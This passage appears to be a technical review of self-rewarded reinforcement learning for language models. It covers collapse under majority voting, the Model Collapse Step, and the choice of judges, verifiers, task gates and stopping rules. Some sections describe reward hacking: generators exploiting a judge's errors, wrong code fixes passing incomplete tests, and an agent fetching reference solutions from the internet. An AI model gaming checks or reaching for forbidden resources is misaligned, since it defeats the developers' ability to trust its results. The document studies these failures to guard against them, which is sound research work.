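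The size of the problem set can't be the only cause of collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained for ten passes on 919 AIME problems, or for three passes on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They chose one version of this subset without an answer key, by taking the problems on which the majority answer had the largest share of the votes. Any explanation therefore has to include the model's initial confidence.

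### How a shared push takes over

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Peize Ding describes the collapse as a race between what the model learns about each problem and what it learns about all of them together. In the basic model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The logit $z_i$ of problem $i$ is the logarithm of the odds of answering +, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 0.5 means about 62%. It has two parts:

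$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem with a strength set by $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could represent a preference for a particular number or answer format.

If the model votes over three samples, the average update to a problem's logit is proportional to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of answering +. This pushes each problem towards the answer it already favours. Across all the problems, the logits change at the rate

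$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F$ over all problems.

The first term is the sharpening that comes from training on the problem itself. It shrinks as the set grows, because training visits each problem only $1/N$ of the time. The second term is the shared push, which doesn't shrink because every problem contributes to $v$. The factor $\lambda$ appears twice because each problem moves $v$ and $v$ moves each problem.

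Suppose the model favours + with a probability of 62% on half the problems and favours − with the same probability on the other half. The two halves' pushes on $v$ are about +0.058 and −0.058, which cancel out. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. Their average is now positive, so $v$ moves further towards +, which increases the imbalance again.

This feedback amplifies a shared push only while the model's favourite answer has a probability below 79%. Above that, $F$ shrinks as confidence rises, and the problems resist the push. The outcome depends on whether the model becomes confident on each problem before the shared push can flip the answers that go against it. In a larger set, the model becomes confident on each problem more slowly, so the push has more time to grow.

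While the problems are undecided, a small shared push grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda^2 N G}$, where

$$G = \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}.$$

Here $a$ is the size of the initial logit, and $F_{\max} \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when the exponent reached about 2.6, which means that random noise had grown roughly 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

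$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G}.$$

For an initial confidence of 0.5, measured as a logit, $F(a)$ is about 0.058 and $G$ is about 0.51. The critical size is then about 506 problems if $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 126 if $\lambda = 0.2$. The formula gives these sizes for other starting points:

| Initial probability of the favourite answer | Critical size, λ = 0.1 | Critical size, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
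| 55% | 190 | 48 |
| 62% | 506 | 126 |
| 70% | 1,900 | 480 |
| 75% | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Above 79% | No collapse | No collapse |

These values of $\lambda$ are illustrative, and nobody measured them in a language model, so the theory isn't supported by the fact that 506 lies between the 128 problems that were safe for He and colleagues and the 512 that were not. The critical size also depends on the optimiser. In the simulations at $\lambda = 0.2$, it was about nine times as large with Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates.

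The theory does fit the stability of training on the easiest third of DAPO, because the model is more confident on those problems. It also fits another experiment, in which Shafayat and colleagues collected votes once, from the starting model, and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and peak accuracy was about the same. Fixed labels differ from problem to problem, so answering 1 to everything would earn very little reward.

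The theory fits the effect of more samples per vote less well. In the simulations, going from 3 samples to 16 raised the critical size from about 540 problems to about 1,560, so larger votes should make collapse less likely. But He et al. saw collapse happen sooner with 16 or 32 samples than with 8. They measured how fast a model collapses, while the theory predicts whether it will, so their result doesn't directly contradict the theory, but the theory doesn't explain it.

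### Tests of the shared push

Simulations of the same equations, with random sampling added, largely confirmed the formula. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial confidence of 0.5, half the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. With $\lambda = 0.2$, half collapsed at about 100. Populations that started above 79% never collapsed, even with ten times as much training.

Ding then trained small Transformers to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Each model learned from correct labels until it was 82% to 92% accurate, then trained on its own majority votes. In the runs that collapsed, the model gave the same answer to every input, and its accuracy fell to 50%.

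To test the cause, Ding removed the shared direction. The modified network processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other. The subtraction cancelled anything that raised both outputs equally, so training could no longer push all the answers the same way. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared parameter back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in these networks.

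The theory was much worse at predicting which ordinary networks would fail. For each network, Ding measured how strongly a training step on one problem affected the others, and used the results to simulate training in advance. The simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of 154 test cases, slightly below the 73% that would have come from always predicting collapse.

Nearly all the errors were collapses that the simulation missed. One network's initial confidence was so high that its $G$ rounded to zero, so the theory predicted that a shared push would barely grow, yet 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed. The simulation was better at ranking runs by risk, mostly because it identified the networks without a shared direction.

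Self-agreement training fails on large problem sets partly because the links between problems change during training. Learning to be more confident on one problem can also make a network more confident on others. This protects the network by helping those other problems settle sooner. In one network, this protection fell to about a sixth of its initial strength within the first pass. The links changed much less in the ordinary networks, so the errors there must have other causes.

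Forcing the answers to stay varied didn't solve the problem either. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across each batch. With the bonus at a strength of 0.5 or more, none of 24 runs ended up giving every input the same answer, compared with 7 of 8 without it. But accuracy still fell to about chance, because the networks had confidently learned an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs evenly. Checking only whether a model repeats one answer would miss this failure.

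Ding did not test a pretrained language model. In the closest evidence available, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found that collapse under majority voting was concentrated in the tokens of the final answer, and that leaving those tokens out of the update prevented it. This would be expected if the shared push is mainly a bias towards a particular answer, but it doesn't identify that bias directly. The runs may also have been too short to rule out a later collapse, since the paper gives training costs for runs of 300 steps and He and colleagues' most stable setting took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

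### Using collapse to forecast gains from training

Models differ greatly in how long they can train before failing. With majority-vote rewards on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, stayed stable throughout. Larger size didn't always help, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-4B-Base.

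He et al. turned these differences into a test called the Model Collapse Step. It uses reward accuracy, the share of samples whose majority-vote reward matches the reward an answer key would give. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, nearly every sample agrees with a wrong majority. A model that collapses later presumably starts with more of its confidence in correct answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning should have more correct answers to reinforce.

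In tests of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the models that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training on correct answers. The timing of collapse, measured as the Model Collapse Step, predicted this gain better than the difference between a model's accuracy on one try and its chance of finding the right answer in 256 tries.

The test takes relatively little compute because the developer can choose settings that speed up the collapse. With small updates, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that the runs took about 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on correct answers. The order of the models stayed fairly similar when the researchers changed the update size or the number of samples.

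However, this evidence comes from only seven models. Three collapsed by step 22, and the other four lasted at least 112 steps. The test may be good at separating weak candidates from strong ones but not precise enough to choose between two strong ones.

Reward accuracy, as He and colleagues define it, compares the votes with an answer key, so their claim that the test needs no correct answers is true only of the training. A developer without a key would need another sign of collapse. A majority-vote reward close to 1 isn't enough, because the model trained on 32 problems reached that reward and kept its accuracy.

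## What to keep outside the loop

A model can score highly on its own votes or grades whether training has succeeded or the model has collapsed, so a developer needs something that training can't change. The developer can put it in the reward, the choice of tasks, the judge, or the decision to stop.

### What supplies the reward

| Source of the reward | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, a proof checker or an answer key | Writing the tests, statements or answers | Covers only what someone wrote down |
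| A stronger separate judge | Running a second model | The generator can learn to exploit its errors |
| Votes from several copies of the model | Memory for each copy | The copies start with the same errors |
| The model's own grades or votes | Extra samples | Training changes the reward |

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared several sources of grades under the same DPO training on GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 7.7% with a strong judge, 3.3% with a confidence score and 1.5% with the model's own grades, and fell by 0.1% with random scores. A second training method fits the whole ranking of the answers instead of only the best and worst. Under that method, the model's own grades left it well below its starting accuracy. The source of the grades mattered much less for Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 84.1% with its own grades and 84.4% with those of a 30-billion-parameter model.

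Tests and proof checkers have an advantage over any judge that trains with the generator. Let $V(x,y)$ be the verdict of a fixed program on answer $y$ to task $x$, with 1 for acceptance. The same answer gets the same verdict at the end of training as at the start, so the wrong answers that pass form a fixed set:

$$B_x = \{\,y : V(x,y)=1 \text{ and } y \text{ is wrong}\,\}.$$

A more capable generator can't enlarge $B_x$, but it can learn to write answers in $B_x$ more often. The check is completely safe only if $B_x$ is empty.

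*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO, using a verifier that formally checked its reasoning. After training, the model got all four of its attempts right on 91.7% of tasks, up from 64.1%. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose to 97.0%, the same as the untrained model's rate of getting at least one of four attempts right. This is also sharpening, but the verifier steered it towards correct answers.

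### When the model does an easy check itself

He et al. tested whether a model can check its own answers when checking is far easier than solving. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place brackets), but checking one takes only three operations.

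In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles, with the model's own right-or-wrong verdict as the reward. On 1,000 other puzzles, both models did much better than when trained with a reward for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the generator began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

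The result is encouraging, but accuracy somewhere above 50% still leaves room for many wrong verdicts. The outcome also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with both judging prompts tested, while the base version worked with only one. He et al. classify this as an external reward because it relies on the task being easy to check. But the verdicts came from the model being trained, so they lack the protection that a fixed program would provide. A few lines of code could check Countdown answers without errors.

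### Incomplete tests and wrong theorems

For programs, $B_x$ can be very large because it contains every program that gives the right output on the tested inputs and a wrong one elsewhere. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 2.3% of the rewarded attempts it sampled from Open-SWE-Traces, an NVIDIA dataset, were wrong fixes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a more active exploit, in which an agent retrieves the reference solution from the internet. Better tests wouldn't prevent that, so the developer has to cut off access.

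Asking a model to write the missing tests is risky because 61.9% of the model-written repair tests in the audit failed on the correct fix, so using them would have penalized correct answers. A developer should keep a new test only if a correct solution passes it and a known wrong one fails it. The audit obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in data from SWE-smith, another training set, and for all 9 in the NVIDIA sample.

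A proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives, but that statement may not express the intended theorem. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formal statement that overlooks this can be impossible to prove, or much easier to prove than the intended theorem. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the checker will correctly accept a worthless proof.

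The danger is greatest when the model also writes the statements, because a reward for successful proofs then favours statements that are easy to prove. People should review a sample of the statements against the original problems. The developer can also use a prover to look for contradictions in each statement's assumptions, although finding none doesn't guarantee that the assumptions are consistent.

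### Why false positives do more harm than false negatives

If the model has to supply some of the reward, accepting wrong answers is usually worse than rejecting right ones. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure three kinds of reward bias. For $G$ samples, let $r_i$ be the reward that sample $i$ receives, $r_i^*$ the reward an answer key would give, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward from the votes of the model that wrote it. The measures are

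$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i-r_i^*|, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i-\tilde r_i|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}}-\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers, FN is the average reward wrongly withheld from right answers, and FP is the average reward wrongly given to wrong answers. Both averages are taken over all samples. Skew is zero if errors are equally common on right and wrong answers, and negative if wrong answers get too much reward. Ordinary majority-vote training has a coupling of exactly 1 because the reward depends only on the model's own votes.

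To compare the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues used an answer key to correct some of the rewards during majority-vote training on synthetic arithmetic:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false positives helped about as much as correcting every false negative. A small example shows why. Suppose that five of eight samples give the wrong answer 17, two give the right answer 19, and one gives 12. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

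| Reward | Samples with 17 | Samples with 19 | Sample with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| False positives corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False negatives corrected | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Answer key | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Correcting only the false positives gives every sample a reward of 0, so the problem has no effect on training. The model misses a chance to learn the right answer but doesn't learn a wrong one. Correcting only the false negatives rewards the correct answer, 19, but the wrong answer, 17, still gains probability and may win the next vote too.

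The correction experiment somewhat exaggerates the difference, because majority voting produces more false positives to correct. Whenever the vote is wrong, the winning answer has at least as many samples as the right one. But over-rewarding was still more harmful in Tan and colleagues' experiment with artificial errors, which kept the total amount of error constant.

### Votes from several copies

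Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER, trains several copies of the model on different questions and pools their votes. The reward for an answer is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{share}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{vote}},$$

where $r_{\text{share}}$ is the answer's share of the pooled samples, $r_{\text{vote}}$ is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ measures how confident the copies are in the most common answer. When confidence is low, the method also uses fewer samples of that answer in the update. After training, it merges the copies into one model.

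The ablations on the arithmetic problems show how much each part contributed:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, majority vote | 57.4% |
| One model, mixed reward | 63.2% |
| Four copies, majority vote | 67.6% |
| Four copies, mixed reward | 69.6% |
| Four copies, mixed reward and sample selection | 71.5% |
| One model, answer key | 93.2% |

Pooling the votes helped most, but an answer key was still almost 22 points better. The gap was much smaller when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO. Training with two copies raised its average over six competition tests from 25.7% to 37.5%, compared with 33.0% for an ordinary majority vote and 38.9% for an answer key. Using a language model's verdicts as the reward lowered the average to 13.4%.

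Two copies need about twice the memory, although the number of samples stays the same. They also start from identical weights, so pooling their votes can't remove an error that both keep making. The pooled vote was 4.9 points more accurate than the average copy midway through training, but only 2.1 points more accurate by the end.

### Which tasks enter training

Correcting every false positive in majority-vote training amounts to removing the problems on which the vote is wrong. A developer can't do this without knowing the answers, but can remove tasks that have no clear answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of filter separately from the reward.

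One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a Python program and an input as the proposer, then predicted the program's output as the solver. The data gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any parseable response entered training.

The solver was rewarded either for matching the actual output or for agreement among its 16 answers. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, and the solver's success was measured against either the actual output or the output the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

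| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Actual output | Actual output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Actual output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Actual output | Actual output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Actual output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Actual output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
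| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. Every run without the gate collapsed, but with it, rewarding the solver for agreement worked almost as well as rewarding it for matching the actual output. Without the gate, the agreement reward led the solver's answers to converge on a shared but wrong response within about 200 steps. Under the actual-output reward, the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so they had no single right answer. The artificial language rules out such programs, and there the actual-output reward prevented collapse without a gate.

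In the Python runs without the gate, agreement training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used actual outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the proposer rewarded on actual outputs wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to agree. But in the artificial language, the run using actual outputs ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the run using the proposer's claims, so the effect may not be general.

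Pu and colleagues' conclusion that a strict gate is sufficient for stability is too broad. DAPO's problems were written for training on checkable answers, and agreement training still collapsed on them. The Python runs also lasted at most 700 steps, but He and colleagues' most stable run took about 1,000 steps to fail. The gate is itself an external check, since it executes every program. The experiment shows that an external check on which tasks enter training can be very effective, even if it plays no part in the reward.

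A strict gate also limits how much the model can learn. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified as new tasks, and progress stopped. When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of invalid programs after 150 strict steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the run that stayed strict. They recommend adding tasks from outside instead.

### Whether to update the judge

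A developer can freeze the judge, update it between rounds, or train it continuously with the generator. Freezing it takes the least work and keeps scores comparable. The reason to update it is that the generator's outputs change as it trains. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) paired a generator with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. The generator with a frozen judge matched the one with an updated judge for three rounds and then levelled off, while the other improved through ten rounds. In *Cooper* (2025), accuracy with a fixed reward model collapsed around step 120 as the reward jumped to nearly 1, which didn't happen when the reward model trained too.

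Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, had one model write both answers and grading rubrics, while a small frozen judge applied the rubrics. They compared training the rubric writer first and then freezing it with alternating between the two roles. The alternating version could also use a kind of training pair that the other couldn't, so the fairest comparison is between runs with the same kind of pair:

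| Comparison | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| *J-Zero*, checkable tasks | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| *J-Zero*, open-ended tasks | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| *Cooper*, MATH-500 | Below 52 after the collapse | 58.1 |
| *EvoLM*, pairs from inferred questions | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| *EvoLM*, pairs from answers written with a rubric | 68.3 | 68.6 |

Updating helped in every row, but barely in the last two. Li and colleagues also varied how often the roles alternated. Switching every 2 steps gave 67.9, every 50 steps 69.3 and every 100 steps 68.7, so updating almost continuously had no advantage. *RL Tango* (2025) reports that training the generator and verifier together worked better than fixing either one, but its verifier learned from known outcomes.

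A fixed judge can also fail even if the generator has not overtaken it. Wang's best frozen judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the generator, yet it ended up accepting more of the generator's wrong answers. In *Cooper*, training improved steadily with a fixed set of rules but collapsed with a fixed reward model, so the problem was the quality of the standard, not that it was fixed.

The case against updating the judge is that its standard changes and that it may learn from bad labels. Chu and colleagues labelled answers assembled from smaller subtasks as better than direct answers. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of comparisons, so most of these labels were probably wrong. The figure later rose to between 70% and 80%. *EvoLM* can label newer answers as better than older ones, which would teach the judge to prefer worse answers if the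 generator were getting worse. Its mathematics rubrics also came to include the expected answer, so an error in that answer leads to an error in the grade, as in commit-first judging.

The judge therefore needs labels that don't come from its own verdicts. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trains its judge without correct answers and rewards it for output that a program can parse. This keeps the loop running but doesn't make the grades accurate. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the judge during each round and update it between rounds on outside labels, much as URPO trains on a mix that includes checked problems and human preferences. The developer should keep the old judge and reject any update that accepts more known wrong answers than the old judge did.

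### Who decides when to stop

The self-score is the easiest stopping signal to get and the least trustworthy. Public benchmarks are better, but they can miss a failure on the training task. Pu and colleagues varied the share of invalid programs that the gate let through. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on predicting program outputs fell to 0.4%, but the average over a mixed set of tests was 32.9%, up slightly from 31.3% at the start, so a developer who watched only the average would have had no reason to stop training.

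The decision to stop training should be based on hidden tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, with a second hidden set for the final measurement. Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its benchmark average began to fall, then reported the best version's scores on the same benchmarks, which tends to inflate the scores of every method.

### A worked design

Consider a coding assistant that writes a function and a paragraph explaining it. Tests can check the function, but only part of the explanation.

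**Reward.** Let $t$ be 1 if the function passes every test and 0 otherwise, and let $e$ be the explanation's grade from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R = t\,(0.8 + 0.2\,e),$$

so a persuasive explanation can't rescue a broken program. The explanation must state the function's output for three given inputs, and a wrong output sets $e$ to 0. A frozen copy of the starting model grades the rest in a separate context. The developer should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would magnify tiny differences in $e$ when all the programs pass.

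A task enters training only if a reference solution passes its tests twice and a deliberately broken version fails them. The tests run without internet access, and the model can't read or edit them.

The developer sets aside 1,000 hidden tasks. Each has an ordinary set of tests, like those used in training, and a thorough set written by other people. At every check, people also grade 200 explanations without seeing the judge's scores, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. Another 1,000 tasks stay sealed until the end.

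**Stopping rules.** The developer writes these down before training:

| Observation on the hidden tasks | Response |
|---|---|
| The share of programs that pass the ordinary tests but fail the thorough ones rises 5 points above its starting value at two checks in a row | Stop, return to the last good version and improve the training tests |
| The judge's average grade for explanations rises by 0.1 more than the human average | Remove $e$ from the reward and continue with tests only |
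| The chance of at least one correct program in 16 attempts falls by 5 points | Stop, then restart from an earlier version with a lower learning rate or an exploration bonus |
| An updated judge accepts more explanations with known errors than the old one | Discard the update and keep the old judge |
| Accuracy on the thorough tests doesn't improve for three checks | End training and keep the best version |

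The thresholds are illustrative, but they have to exceed the sampling error. If 10% of the 1,000 programs pass the ordinary tests and fail the thorough ones, the margin of error is about 1.9 points for a single check and 2.6 points for the change between two checks. A rise of 5 points is therefore unlikely to be chance. For 200 human grades with a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error for a change in the average grade is about 0.05.

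The developer then runs the chosen version once on the sealed tasks and reports that result, even if it is lower than the score that led to the choice.
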